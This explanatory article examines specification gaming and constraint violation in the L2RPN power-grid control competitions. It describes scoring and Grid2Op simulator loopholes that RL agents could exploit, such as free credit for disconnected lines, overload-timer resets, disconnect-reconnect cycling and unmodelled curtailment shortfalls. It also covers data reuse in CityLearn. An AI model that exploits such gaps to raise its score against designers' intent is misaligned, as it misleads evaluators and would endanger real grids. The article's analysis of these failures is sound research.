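# Specification gaming and constraint violation in grid-control reinforcement learning competitions

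## How a grid-control competition works

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs operate a simulated electricity grid. RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage network, launched the series in 2019 with academic partners. Entrants submit a program, and the organisers run it on unseen scenarios and use a formula to score the outcome. Many of the leading entrants trained their programs by trial and error in the simulator.

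A grid-control competition uses a score to represent what grid operators want. If the score does this poorly, a program can rank high by doing something no operator would accept. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Constraint violation is a different problem, in which a program breaks an operating limit or rule, whether or not this raises its score.

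### What a transmission operator does

A transmission grid carries power at about 100,000 volts or more between power stations and the substations that feed local networks. Its operator must meet three conditions everywhere and at all times: no equipment may exceed its thermal limit, voltage must stay within a set range, and generation must equal consumption. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), the white paper by Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues that introduced the problem to machine-learning researchers, explains these conditions.

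The thermal limit is the greatest current a line may carry for long. The heat produced in a line is proportional to the square of the current, so 10 per cent more current produces 21 per cent more heat. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, electricity can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. It is better to disconnect an overloaded line than to let it sag that far, but its power then takes other routes, and another line may overload and disconnect. Engineers call this chain of disconnections a cascading failure.

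The grid's frequency, which should be 50 hertz in Europe, shows whether supply and demand are balanced. It falls when there is too little generation and rises when there is too much, and a deviation of roughly 2 hertz would probably collapse the whole system. Operators also plan for accidents by following the N-1 security rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single element.

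When a line nears its limit, an operator can change the power flowing into the grid or change the grid itself. Redispatching means paying some power stations to produce more and others less. It works but is expensive. Christian Merz of Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany, put Germany's redispatch costs for 2022 at €4.2 billion in a talk included in TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network Delft 2023* (2023). Curtailment, a related measure, caps the output of wind or solar plants.

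Topology actions cost almost nothing by comparison. An operator can switch a line in or out, or rearrange a substation. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads attach to metal bars called busbars. Moving some of them to a second busbar turns one junction into two and changes the paths the current takes. Twenty lines that can each be on or off already allow more than a million settings, without counting changes to substations. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), conventional optimisation is bad at finding the best layout at scale, and operators rely on experience. RTE set up the competition to find out whether learning programs could do better.

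### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from the results of its actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions according to its policy, which in most modern systems is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. On a grid with one step every five minutes and γ at 0.99, a reward 24 hours away counts about a twentieth as much as an immediate one.

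In L2RPN, the reward is separate from the score. The organisers set the score and use it to rank entries. Each team designs its own reward, the signal its agent trains on, and may choose any reward it thinks will produce a good score. If an agent exploits a flaw in its team's reward and scores badly, only that team is harmed, whereas an agent that exploits a flaw in the score makes the ranking misleading for everyone who reads it.

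### One five-minute step

The first edition used a simulator called pypownet. Since 2020 the competitions have run on Grid2Op, an open-source package from RTE that divides time into five-minute steps, or 2,016 a week. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a run as two calls that repeat until the scenario ends or the grid blacks out. The agent takes an observation and returns an action, then the environment takes that action and returns the next observation.

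Suppose a power line carries 1,060 amperes against a thermal limit of 1,000. The agent's observation includes the line's loading, which is the ratio of its current to its limit, in this case 1.06. It also includes the flow on every other line, the production and consumption at every node, the layout of each substation and how long any disconnected line has been out. The agent therefore sees the complete state of the grid, which human operators can't always do.

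Next the agent decides whether to act. Almost every successful entry has had an activation threshold, a loading below which it leaves the grid alone. Here the loading has passed the threshold, so the agent looks for a remedy, perhaps splitting a substation upstream. Before acting, it can use Grid2Op to simulate the result. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top ten teams on both tracks of the late-2020 edition all did this. The simulation cannot predict which line will fail next or exactly how demand will change.

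The environment then checks the proposed action against the operating rules. By default, an agent may alter one substation and switch one line per step. Equipment that has just been changed cannot be changed again until a cooldown period ends. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) gives 15 minutes as an example. A line that has failed may be unavailable for hours. A well-formed command that breaks one of these rules is an illegal action, and in the 2019 edition it scored zero for that step.

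After the rule check, Grid2Op calculates the power flow, which is the currents and voltages that result from generation, demand and the grid's layout. It takes the next five minutes of production and consumption from prepared time series and applies any planned maintenance. In some editions it also applies the moves of an opponent, a program that disconnects lines to test the agent. The environment manages voltage and the overall balance of supply and demand automatically, so the agent is directly responsible for only one of the operator's three conditions, the thermal limits.

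Simulated protections automatically disconnect a line that stays above its limit for too long. The allowed time was two steps in 2019 and about 15 minutes in 2021. If the January line is still at 1.06 when that time runs out, it disconnects, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, and a cascade may begin. If some consumption loses its supply, the episode ends early, which the organisers call a "game over". Otherwise the environment returns a new observation and a reward, and the simulated time advances to five past six.

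Teams can practice this loop as often as they like on their own computers, with training data that can cover many simulated years. The contest starts with a warm-up phase, when entrants try the software and report faults. In the development phase they get feedback on validation scenarios, and in the final test each entry runs on hidden scenarios. In late 2020 the test covered 24 separate weeks, two from each month of the year, and the final score was the average score across them. On the scale used since then, an agent that never acts gets roughly zero and the maximum is 100.

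### Editions from 2019 to 2026

Most editions took their name from the artificial-intelligence conference that hosted them. The first ran for six weeks from May 2019 on a standard 14-substation test grid. It left out maintenance and line failures because a grid that small would often have had no way to survive them, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019). Later editions added both as the grids grew.

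| Edition | Simulated grid | Actions open to the agent | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, IJCNN | 14 substations, 20 lines, 5 generators | Topology | First edition |
| 2020, WCCI | 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators | Topology | Grid2Op; planned maintenance |
| 2020, NeurIPS | 36 substations on the robustness track, 118 on the adaptability track | Topology, redispatching | Opponent on the first track; changing shares of renewables on the second |
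| 2021, ICAPS | 36 substations | Topology, redispatching, curtailment | Alarms to a simulated human operator with limited attention |
| 2022, WCCI | 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators, 7 batteries | Topology, redispatching, curtailment, storage | Energy mix with under 3 per cent fossil generation |
| 2023, Delft | As in 2022 | As in 2022 | A rerun for new entrants |
| 2023, Île-de-France | 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators, with storage | As in 2022, with topology actions in three zones at once | Alerts about line failures the agent might not survive; a test on a second, more realistic simulator |

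The two contests of 2023 are easy to confuse. The Delft edition reused the 2022 environment and drew 12 teams and 410 submissions. Its warm-up opened in June and its final test in September, according to CodaLab's submission page, *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023). RTE held the other with the Île-de-France region around Paris, which offered a grand prize of up to €500,000, according to the announcement *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023). Van der Sar and colleagues merge the two in their survey and place the consultancy Artelys second in the Delft contest. Delft's own slides list a team with a member from Beihang University in second place. Artelys entered the Île-de-France contest and came first on its main track, according to its own account, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024).

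The annual challenges ran from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), and the series appears to have stopped then. AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include RTE and the grid operator TenneT, is preparing a follow-up. The project uses Grid2Op as its power-grid environment and is due to end in March 2027, according to *AINETUS*, a presentation by its coordinator (Bessa, 2026). AI4REALNET's sign-up form, *AI Competitions*, promised a power-grid contest for 2026, with details to follow. The project had launched its railway contest by May 2026, when Egli (2026) posted a call for entrants in *Flatland-rl*.

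Researchers have continued this work with benchmarks that offer no prize. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) divide control of a grid among several agents. Their reasons are that real grid control is often decentralised and that L2RPN research had mostly studied one agent at a time.

The smallest grid, with 14 substations, no longer poses much difficulty. Zetto and colleagues trained an agent that searches ahead through possible moves, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. On this grid it survived an average of 98.43 per cent of a four-week horizon, compared with 10.5 per cent for an agent that did nothing. The 118-substation grid left more room for improvement in 2023, when the winning scores were 58.98 in Delft and 64.96 in Île-de-France. These two scores are not directly comparable because the second includes marks for alerts and for avoiding curtailment.

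### What counts as gaming

An agent can earn a high score by strange means without gaming the specification. In the January example, it might cool the overloaded line by splitting a substation that no engineer would have thought to split, and the engineers might then adopt the move. This is ordinary optimisation, which RTE hoped to see when it started the competition. In their paper on trust, Marot and colleagues expect agents to surprise operators in this way and sometimes to teach them. If the agent misjudges the same split and blacks out the region, that isn't specification gaming either, because the agent pursued the intended goal and lost points for failing.

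An agent can violate a constraint without gaming the specification. An agent that lets a line run at 104 per cent for ten minutes while it arranges a remedy has exceeded a thermal limit, but the organisers built in a delay before disconnection to give agents time to react. If the timer restarted whenever the loading dipped below 100 per cent, an agent could learn to lower the loading for one step in every three, keeping the line overloaded for the rest of the evening and saving the cost of redispatching. This agent would exceed the same limit, but it would also be gaming the specification, because it would gain points from a delay that was meant to allow time for a remedy.

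Whether an agent is gaming the specification therefore depends on what the designers intended, which is not always recorded. The white paper by Kelly and colleagues says that an agent should run the grid as cheaply as it can without endangering people or damaging equipment. That general aim is enough to judge flagrant cases, but others remain unclear. Organisers can help by explaining what they left out, as they did for line failures in 2019. An agent that made no provision for such failures that year was doing the task as set, though the same behaviour would be unwelcome in a control room.

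Evidence also varies in strength. A gap in the score, the simulator or the rules is a loophole whether or not any agent has used it, and it would be unfair to treat every loophole as a misdeed. Three labels keep the cases apart, each shown with an invented example:

- A documented exploit needs a record of an agent using a gap and gaining by it. Example: the scorer reads line currents only on the hour, and an agent's logs show it overloading a line between readings, week after week, to save money.
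- An open loophole is a gap with no recorded use. Example: the scorer reads line currents only on the hour, anyone can see as much in the code, and no known agent has taken advantage.
- An unpunished shortfall is behaviour that operators would object to and that costs the agent no points. Example: an agent keeps every line within its limit by working the same circuit breaker forty times a day, and the score takes no account of wear.

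The third label does not specify why the agent behaves as it does. The agent may overwork the breaker simply because nothing in training discouraged it. If further evidence showed that overworking the breaker raised the agent's score, and that the designers had not meant to allow this, the case would count as a documented exploit.

Exploits may be under-reported. The warm-up phase exists partly so that entrants can report bugs, and a bug that the organisers fix at that stage may never appear in a paper about the results. Published accounts also concentrate on the winners. For the first 2020 edition, the series' website, L2RPN's *Competitions*, published a leaderboard restricted to entries that beat the do-nothing agent and complied with the rules. This filter suggests that the organisers had non-compliant entries to remove, or thought they might. The website gives no details, so any such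 entries cannot be classified.

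## How competition scores steered the agents

In 2019 the organisers scored agents on how much spare capacity they left on the grid. For each line, Marot and colleagues defined a margin, which is the unused share of the line's thermal limit:

margin = max(0, 1 − current ÷ limit)

They converted each margin into a credit and added up the credits of all 20 lines at every five-minute step:

credit = 1 − (1 − margin)²

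For a line within its limit, the credit is one minus the square of the loading.

| Line loading | Margin | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 120% | 0 | 0 |

Agents score more for reducing the load on a heavily loaded line than for the same reduction on a lightly loaded one. Cutting a line's load from 90 to 80 per cent of capacity adds 0.17 to the score, while cutting it from 30 to 20 per cent adds only 0.05. The organisers chose this scoring because heavily loaded lines are the first to become bottlenecks.

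A line loaded above its limit gets zero credit, whether it is at 101 or 150 per cent, so an agent that reduces a severe overload to a slight one gains nothing at that step. It could even raise its score by making an overload worse. Pushing one line from 105 to 130 per cent leaves that line's credit at zero, and if this brings a neighbour down from 90 to 70 per cent, the score rises by 0.32. The gain would be brief, because the overloaded line would disconnect after two steps, and a cascade that ended the episode reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero.

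The flat stretch also hindered training, because a learning program improves by following small differences in reward, and above the limit there were none. Marot and colleagues concluded that their score made a poor training reward for this reason. LearningRL, one of the leading teams, trained its agent on a reward of its own that penalised overloads heavily.

### Credit for disconnected lines

A disconnected line carries no current, so the formula gives it a margin of 1 and full credit, as if all its capacity were available. But *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (Lerousseau, 2021), which describes the simulator behind the 2019 contest, explains that switching lines off only lowers a grid's capacity. In practice, dispatchers disconnect lines only for maintenance such as repairs and painting.

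An agent could raise its score by disconnecting a line, as an invented example shows. Two parallel lines with limits of 100 and 300 amperes share 120 amperes equally. Their loadings are 60 and 20 per cent, and they receive credits of 0.64 and 0.96, for a total of 1.60. If the agent disconnects the smaller line, the larger one carries all 120 amperes at 40 per cent loading and receives 0.84. The disconnected line receives 1, so the total rises to 1.84. The connection now has no backup, but the 2019 contest included no line failures that would have penalised the agent for this.

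Disconnecting a line does not always raise the total. If both lines had a limit of 200 amperes, disconnecting one would lower the total from 1.82 to 1.64. Disconnecting every line would in principle earn the maximum credit, but it would also cut off consumers and end the episode.

Grid2Op contains a reward that its developers label as the historical one from 2019. The code computes one minus the squared loading for every line, including disconnected ones. This is strong evidence that the organisers did not exclude disconnected lines, but not proof, because the 2019 contest ran on an older simulator, pypownet. The comment above the code describes a different formula, the square of the margin, which would give a line at 90 per cent loading a credit of 0.01 instead of 0.19. It would also reward agents most for relieving lines that were already lightly loaded, the opposite of what the organisers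 wanted. Both formulas give a disconnected line full credit.

The free credit is a loophole, but published accounts of the contest describe no agent that disconnected lines to collect it. According to Marot and colleagues, most entrants left line switching out of their agents' options. They describe it as sometimes useful for rerouting power when nothing is overloaded, but often harmful when the grid is under strain. One team, Menardpr, used only line switching, because a short list of actions let its search finish within the time limit. Its agent may have collected the credit incidentally, but it also failed one of the test scenarios.

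*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes the 2019 formula as the conventional L2RPN reward and reports that researchers have widely adopted it as a default. An agent trained on this formula today may learn to value a disconnected line, even if it is later ranked by a different score.

### Survival before efficiency

The 2019 score required an agent to finish each scenario and was also meant to make it keep improving the margins along the way. With only ten test scenarios, a single blackout was enough to keep a team from winning, so entrants concentrated on finishing.

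The agent from the team Lebron James, which finished every test scenario, had a rule to do nothing while every line was below 80 per cent of its limit. A line at 79 per cent earns a credit of only 0.38, so the agent gave up points for a steadier grid.

Marot and colleagues built an oracle, a program that sees the whole scenario in advance, to find out how many points the agents had missed. They ran each test scenario under thousands of fixed grid layouts and recorded the points each layout would earn at every step. They then linked the layouts wherever the rules allowed an agent to move from one to another, and searched for the sequence with the highest total. On the resulting scale, doing nothing scores 0 and the oracle scores 100.

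Lebron James scored between 47 and 93 on the ten scenarios, with an average of 72. Smart Dispatcher, a system of expert rules that acted far more often, averaged 43 and in one scenario scored −10.5, worse than doing nothing. It tended to switch back and forth when the grid was heavily loaded, and the organisers suspected it of causing some of the overloads.

No agent could have closed the whole gap, because the oracle knew the future. The oracle could also switch four of the lines, so some of its lead may have come from the unearned credit for disconnected lines. Even so, the organisers concluded that the agents had done poorly at continuous improvement and that future scores should reward it more.

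The oracle acted every two or three steps on average, or roughly 100 to 140 times a day, on a grid with 14 substations. The score had no penalty for switching, so the best possible result required switching often enough to wear out equipment and occupy a control room all day. The entrants' sparing use of switching may have been closer to what operators want, even though the oracle's score was nearly perfect.

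### The scale introduced in 2020

For the late-2020 edition, the organisers based the score on the cumulative cost of operating the grid, scaled from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout scored −100, as did exceeding the 30-minute computing limit. Matching the do-nothing agent's result scored 0, and completing the week scored 80. Agents could earn up to 20 more points by also reducing the cost of energy losses.

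The scale was very steep just below zero. In their retrospective, Marot and colleagues call it "a bit too harsh" there, because an agent could lose up to 20 points over a few steps. The scale was this steep because the range from −100 to 0 had to fit between the start of the week and when the do-nothing agent failed.

Suppose the do-nothing agent blacks out after 50 of the week's 2,016 steps, and points accrue evenly between the fixed marks. An agent that fails ten steps earlier loses 20 points, while one that survives ten steps longer gains only 0.4. Suppose also that a rescue attempt would keep the grid running for one more day if it succeeded, gaining about 12 points, but would bring the blackout forward by ten steps (50 minutes) if it failed. The attempt would raise the agent's expected score only if it succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time. An operator facing a certain blackout would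 probably accept much worse odds.

Because the final score was an average over 24 weeks, losing 20 points in one week lowered an agent's final score by 0.83 points. That was small compared with the winner's lead of more than 12 points on the robustness track. On the adaptability track, second and third place were only 0.06 points apart, so one such loss could have decided their order, though nothing published indicates that it did.

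No team won any of the 20 points for lower costs. The winning team, from Baidu, trained its agent only on survival time. Collecting all 20 points in just three of the 24 weeks would have added 2.5 points to a team's average, more than the 1.74 that separated first from second on the adaptability track. But agents still failed to finish many weeks, and a team could gain far more by surviving one of those. Marot and colleagues could not tell whether the extra task was too hard or the reward for it too small. The missed points did not affect the ranking, because every team missed all of them.

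The scale has since also been used to check agents trained on a separate reward. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns of "reward farming", in which an agent pursues its training reward at the expense of everything the reward leaves out, so its experiments also rate the trained agents on a version of the L2RPN score. This check helps only where the score and the reward have different weaknesses, and both may leave out the same thing, such as the wear caused by frequent switching.

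### The 2022 cost score

The 2022 score, as Serré and colleagues describe it, had three cost components:

- **Energy losses:** the electricity lost as heat in the lines, multiplied by the current price per megawatt-hour.
- **Operations:** the cost of changing power stations' output, which depends on the energy market, and a fixed cost per megawatt-hour for using batteries.
- **Blackout:** the electricity still to be supplied when the grid fails, multiplied by the current price.

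The organisers normalised the result to between −100 and 100, again with the do-nothing agent at zero. Serré and colleagues state that a blackout costs much more than the other two items, so an agent that completes a scenario always outscores one that does not.

The three definitions do not guarantee that an agent that survives will score better than one that blacks out. If the grid fails in the last hour of a week, only one hour of demand goes unsupplied. An agent that survives the week but spends an average of 2 per cent of the value of demand on redispatching pays the equivalent of more than three hours of demand. On raw cost, an agent that spent very little on redispatching and blacked out in the last hour would do better. The normalisation may prevent this, and the cost formula in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* multiplies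 the blackout term by a factor greater than 1, which would make such cases rarer. Without a published example of an agent that saved money by letting the grid fail late, this is at most a potential loophole.

### Accounting errors in Grid2Op

The developers later found mistakes in the arithmetic behind their cost score. The release notes from Grid2Op (2026) list three corrections that affected competition scores.

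The most serious error confused megawatts with megawatt-hours. Megawatts measure the rate at which a plant produces energy, while prices apply to megawatt-hours, the amount produced. A plant running at 120 megawatts produces 10 megawatt-hours in a five-minute step. At €50 per megawatt-hour, that energy costs €500, but multiplying the price by 120 gives €6,000. Version 1.7.0 corrected the error and listed the 2020 and 2021 competition scores among those affected.

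By then both contests were over. The developers had designated version 1.6.1 for ranking the 2021 entries, so the organisers probably ranked them with the error in place. If every cost was 12 times too high, the order would not have changed, because the score compares an agent's cost with the do-nothing agent's and the factor cancels out. If the error inflated only some of the costs, it changed their relative weight and could have changed the order of entries with close scores. The release notes do not specify which costs were wrong or mention a revised ranking.

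A second correction concerned the do-nothing baseline. The 2020 score packaged with Grid2Op had mixed up two reference agents, one that never acts and one that only reconnects lines. Version 1.6.0 corrected the package to match the score that the organisers had used in the competitions. The error therefore did not affect the official ranking, but it could have misled researchers who scored their own agents with the package. Marot and colleagues report that the two agents scored far apart on the late-2020 robustness task, with 10.76 for the reconnecting agent and 0 for the one that never acts.

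The third error was in the formula for redispatching costs in the 2022 contest. The developers called it slight and corrected it in version 1.7.2, dated 5 July 2022. The development phase opened that day, and the organisers had scheduled the final test for 15 September, which left them ample time to install the correction before the final ranking. However, according to the notes for the preceding version, the contest would most likely run on that version, and the notes do not record whether the organisers switched.

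None of the three pricing errors is evidence of gaming. No published account describes a team that noticed one and adjusted its agent to profit from it. The errors are best classed as loopholes, which the developers have since closed.

### Gains from the metric in other energy contests

There was a clearer case of gaming in a related contest, where entrants built fast approximations of power-flow calculations instead of controlling a grid. The organisers judged the entries on several groups of criteria, including speed. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) reports that the organisers manually eliminated two submissions that had pursued only speed. One had reached third place on the public leaderboard despite scoring zero on the machine-learning criteria, because the combined score let speed make up for that failure. The people who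 built the entries were responsible for this exploit, not a learned agent.

The CityLearn Challenge, which began in 2020, is closer to L2RPN. Its entrants write programs that control energy storage in groups of buildings. Nweye, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *The CityLearn Challenge 2022*, describe an edition based on 17 houses in Fontana, California, each with a battery. The final score gave equal weight to three quantities, each divided by its value when the batteries stay idle, so lower was better:

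- The electricity cost is the sum over all hours of max(0, consumption × price).
- Carbon emissions use the same formula, with carbon intensity in place of price.
- The grid measure is the average of two ratios, one for hour-to-hour changes in consumption and one for how far the monthly peak exceeds average use.

Like the 2019 L2RPN score, the cost formula has a flat stretch. When the houses together export power, the cost is zero however much they export. The grid measure partly offsets this by penalizing the agent for large swings in exports.

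The winner's advantage came from the grid measure. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a thesis by a member of the sixth-placed team, reproduces the final results. The winner and the sixth-placed team had the same cost score, 0.718, and the third- and fourth-placed teams had slightly lower emissions than the winner. On the grid measure, the winner scored 0.821 and the sixth-placed team 0.893. Most entrants barely improved the grid measure, with a median score of 0.996, compared with 0.792 for cost.

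This was ordinary optimisation, since the organisers had introduced the grid measure in the last phase to get entrants to work on it. A neglected objective decided the CityLearn contest, whereas nobody in L2RPN collected the points for lower costs. CityLearn entrants could pursue all three objectives from the start because an idle battery does not cause a blackout. L2RPN entrants first had to keep the grid running, and they spent most of their effort on that.

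### Gains from familiar data

An agent can also score well because the test includes data it was trained on. CityLearn's 2022 organisers divided the houses into five for training, five for validation and seven for the final test. They published a full year of data for the training houses and kept the rest private. The final score included all three groups, with weights of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, so a fifth of it depended on houses whose data every entrant had.

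The private houses shared the same weather, electricity prices and carbon intensity as the other two groups, and only the files for individual buildings differed. An entrant could therefore look up those exact conditions for the test year in the public files.

At least one successful team, third-placed CUFE, seems to have used this overlap. Its agent predicted each house's consumption and solar output for the next 24 hours partly from a weighted combination of data from the five training houses. In the formula that Nweye and colleagues print, the training houses' figures cover the same 24 hours the agent was predicting. If these were recorded values, as the description suggests, the agent was using the neighbours' future readings, which a real battery controller would not have.

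The organisers reviewed the finalists' code for fair use of data and for leaked datasets, and CUFE kept its place. The training data was public, so using it was not a leak. The account does not measure how much the method improved CUFE's score, so this is not a documented exploit. It is still the strongest published sign that a CityLearn entrant benefited from reused data.

The second-placed team, ambitiousengineers, used future data more openly. In the first phase, when every house in the evaluation was public, its agent planned with the actual future costs and energy use. When private houses entered the evaluation, the team replaced the future energy values with forecasts. The first phase did not determine the winners, so using the actual values brought the team no prize. Nweye and colleagues recommend excluding the first phase from future evaluations, though mainly because the software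 may still contain bugs at that stage.

Earlier CityLearn editions handled the problem differently. In 2020, according to *CityLearn* (2020), the organisers used one dataset for training, a second for the leaderboard and a third to determine the winner. In the 2021 edition, which *Winning the CityLearn Challenge* (2022) describes from a winning team's perspective, agents improved their policies during the simulated period on which they were scored, so they had less opportunity to train on a known test beforehand.

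In late 2020, L2RPN's separate test scenarios showed that UN-aiGridOperator had fitted its agent too closely to the validation scenarios. Marot and colleagues report that the agent lost 10 points when it moved to the final test. Under CityLearn's 2022 weights, half the final score came from houses that entrants had already trained on or received feedback about, so a drop of that size on new data would have lowered the total by only 5 points.

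*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a newer contest in building control, falls between the two designs. Its public leaderboard uses a rotating selection from the evaluation set of six held-out buildings, and the final ranking uses all six. Rotation makes it harder to tune an agent to any one building, but the buildings behind the public scores still count toward the final ranking.

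## Where the simulated grid departs from a real one

Even a well-designed score can mislead if the simulator calculates the wrong result. L2RPN agents get almost all their experience from the simulator because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, they cannot learn by trial and error on a physical network. If the simulator lets a power station change its output faster than a real one could, an agent learns that power stations can do this.

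Training also makes an agent favour the simulator errors that help it. Suppose an error makes one action in 10,000 clear an overload that it would not clear on a real grid. An engineer testing the simulator by hand might never find it, but an agent that tries actions at random for ten million steps will find it about 1,000 times and receive an unusually high reward each time. Training then makes the action more likely, so the agent encounters the error more often. An error that makes the simulated grid harsher than a real one teaches the agent to avoid actions that trigger it.

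A fault in the environment can raise a competition score only if the organisers' copy of the software has it too. Otherwise, the behaviour the agent learned from the fault no longer works in the test. Grid2Op's release notes are the fullest record of such faults, although the developers seldom explain in them who found a fault or how.

### Power that no plant could supply

When an agent redispatches or curtails, the environment has to keep supply equal to demand. Grid2Op's *Elements modeled in this environment and their main properties* gives the equations. Each plant's output is its market schedule plus a correction, and on a grid without batteries the corrections must meet these conditions:

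- Every plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- No plant's output changes by more than its ramp limit, the most it can move in one five-minute step.
- The corrections add up to the power lost through curtailment.

The agent has no access to the coming schedule, so its request will rarely meet all of these constraints exactly. The environment searches for the closest set of corrections that does meet them, and ends the episode if none exists.

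Before version 1.7.0, released around spring 2022, this check sometimes rejected feasible redispatching and sometimes accepted infeasible redispatching, mainly when an agent had heavily used curtailment and storage.

Suppose the lines leading away from a group of wind farms are overloaded, and an agent cuts the farms' output by 300 megawatts in one step. If the other plants can add only 200 megawatts in five minutes, the grid is 100 megawatts short. On a real grid, the frequency would fall, and the operator would have to use reserves or cut off consumers. If the environment did not model the shortfall, the agent would clear the overload and continue. It could learn to respond to every overload with sudden, deep curtailment.

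The 2021 contest allowed curtailment and designated version 1.6.1, which predates the fix, so entrants may have been able to use this loophole. The release notes do not give the error's origin, and no published account describes an agent that used it.

A related gap concerns the slack generator, which covers the losses in the lines because they are unknown until the power-flow calculation is complete. In an early release, the developers removed losses from the redispatching calculation because changes in losses had been invalidating actions that involved no redispatching. According to the Grid2Op notes, this meant the slack generator might break its ramp and output limits. The observation format had allowed for outputs up to 101 per cent of a plant's maximum, but the developers raised this to 130 per cent in version 1.7.0 because the old range was sometimes too small.

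An agent could therefore choose a layout that draws more from the slack generator than the plant could produce. Grid2Op version 1.11.0, from spring 2025, added an optional setting that ends the episode when a generator breaks its limits. An early fix listed in Grid2Op's notes dealt with generators whose output could become negative. A generator with that fault would absorb surplus power like a battery that never fills up. There is no record of an agent exploiting either problem.

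### Equipment cut off without consequences

Splitting a substation can leave a piece of equipment alone on a busbar, with no line to the rest of the grid. If the equipment is a consumer, the episode should end, but whether it did has depended on the solver, the program that calculates the power flow.

Grid2Op's *Releases* page lists several fixes to the handling of isolated equipment in version 1.9.6, from late 2023. Until then, PandaPowerBackend, one of the solvers that work with Grid2Op, automatically disconnected a battery left alone on a busbar, and the episode continued. The developers thought that other solvers probably did not do this. Since version 1.9.6, the calculation fails, even if the battery was idle. The same version changed the treatment of shunts, devices that help regulate voltage. The solver had accepted a shunt connected to nothing else in DC power flow, a simplified calculation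 that ignores line losses and differences in voltage level.

Both faults let agents use a few layouts that should have ended the episode. The advantage was probably small, since a real grid can lose an idle battery without a blackout. An agent trained on this solver and tested on a stricter one would have done worse, because a layout it had learned to use would end the episode.

A third, more important repair in version 1.9.6 made PandaPowerBackend raise an error when a consumer was isolated in DC mode. Before that, an agent could have relieved a line by cutting off a consumer the line supplied, without ending the episode. An early release had already fixed a similar fault, in which incorrect voltages hid some isolated consumers. Most Grid2Op environments use the full AC calculation by default, so the DC fault was mainly a risk for researchers who trained with the simplified DC calculation.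 The notes do not connect either fault with a competition entry.

Since version 1.11.0, an optional setting, off by default, lets an episode continue after an agent disconnects consumers. Anyone who turns it on needs a score that penalizes unserved demand, or disconnecting consumers will again look like an easy remedy.

### Overload timers and cascades

Grid2Op's overload timer behaves like the hypothetical one in the January example. According to Grid2Op's description of its decision process, at the end of each step the environment adds one to the count for every overloaded line and resets the count for every other line to zero. A real line that drops to 99 per cent of its limit for five minutes is still almost as hot as before, but the simulated line's count goes back to zero.

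The developers describe how an agent can exploit the different waiting times for reconnecting a line. It disconnects the line just before the protection would, then reconnects it as soon as possible, which they call "(very) bad practice" in real-time operation. If the agent must wait three five-minute steps after its own switching but 12 after an automatic disconnection, it gets the line back after 15 minutes instead of an hour. It can repeat the cycle if the other lines can carry the power in the meantime.

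This is the clearest open loophole in the simulator, because the developers have publicly explained it and left it in place. No published account describes an agent that used it, but an agent could have learned to do so without anyone noticing, since its logs would record only a line going in and out of service.

A smaller difference is that the environment, by default, compares the current with the thermal limit at only one end of each line. The currents at the two ends often differ slightly, so the unchecked end can exceed the limit without starting the timer.

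When the protections disconnect a line, the environment recalculates the flows and checks every line again, repeating this within a single step until no more lines disconnect. Until version 1.11.0, the software updated the waiting times incorrectly if such a cascade lasted more than one round. It is unclear from the notes whether the waits became too short or too long. If they were too short, an agent could have reconnected lines earlier than the rules allowed, when the grid most needed them. It would have had little reason to cause a cascade for this, because the harm from a cascade usually far outweighs the benefit of an early reconnection. There is also no record of an agent exploiting this error.

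Version 1.11.0 also corrected the threshold for severe overloads, at which Grid2Op disconnects a line immediately. Since version 1.9.3, users could raise the level at which the delayed protection starts counting, but doing so also raised the threshold for immediate disconnection. With the delayed protection set at 110 per cent and the immediate one at 200 per cent, a line would not disconnect immediately until it reached 220 per cent. The bug had no effect when the delayed protection kept its ordinary level of 100 per cent.

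### When the look-ahead and the real step disagree

Some faults affected only the look-ahead, the function that lets an agent simulate an action before taking it. These faults could not raise a score directly, because the organisers score only the real step. They could still mislead an agent that searches through many candidate actions, because the search picks out actions whose benefits the look-ahead overestimates. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 actions, of which five would clear an overload, and the look-ahead wrongly predicts that 1 per cent of the rest would also clear it. About 15 actions will look promising, but about ten of them will fail.

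Waiting times caused some of the disagreement between the look-ahead and the real step. The developers fixed one mismatch in an early release and returned to the problem in version 1.8.0, around the end of 2022. In the notes for that version, "cooldowns are not consistent" is almost certainly a typo for "now consistent", because the notes then describe a single rule for both functions. Under this rule, changing a line or substation that still has waiting time left is illegal in both. Before the fix, an agent could have used the look-ahead to choose a remedy that the environment then rejected.

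Version 1.11.0 removed two other differences. Previously, if an agent asked to reconnect a line without naming a busbar, the look-ahead could differ from the real step. If it tested reconnecting a consumer, battery or shunt, the result could depend on what it had tested earlier.

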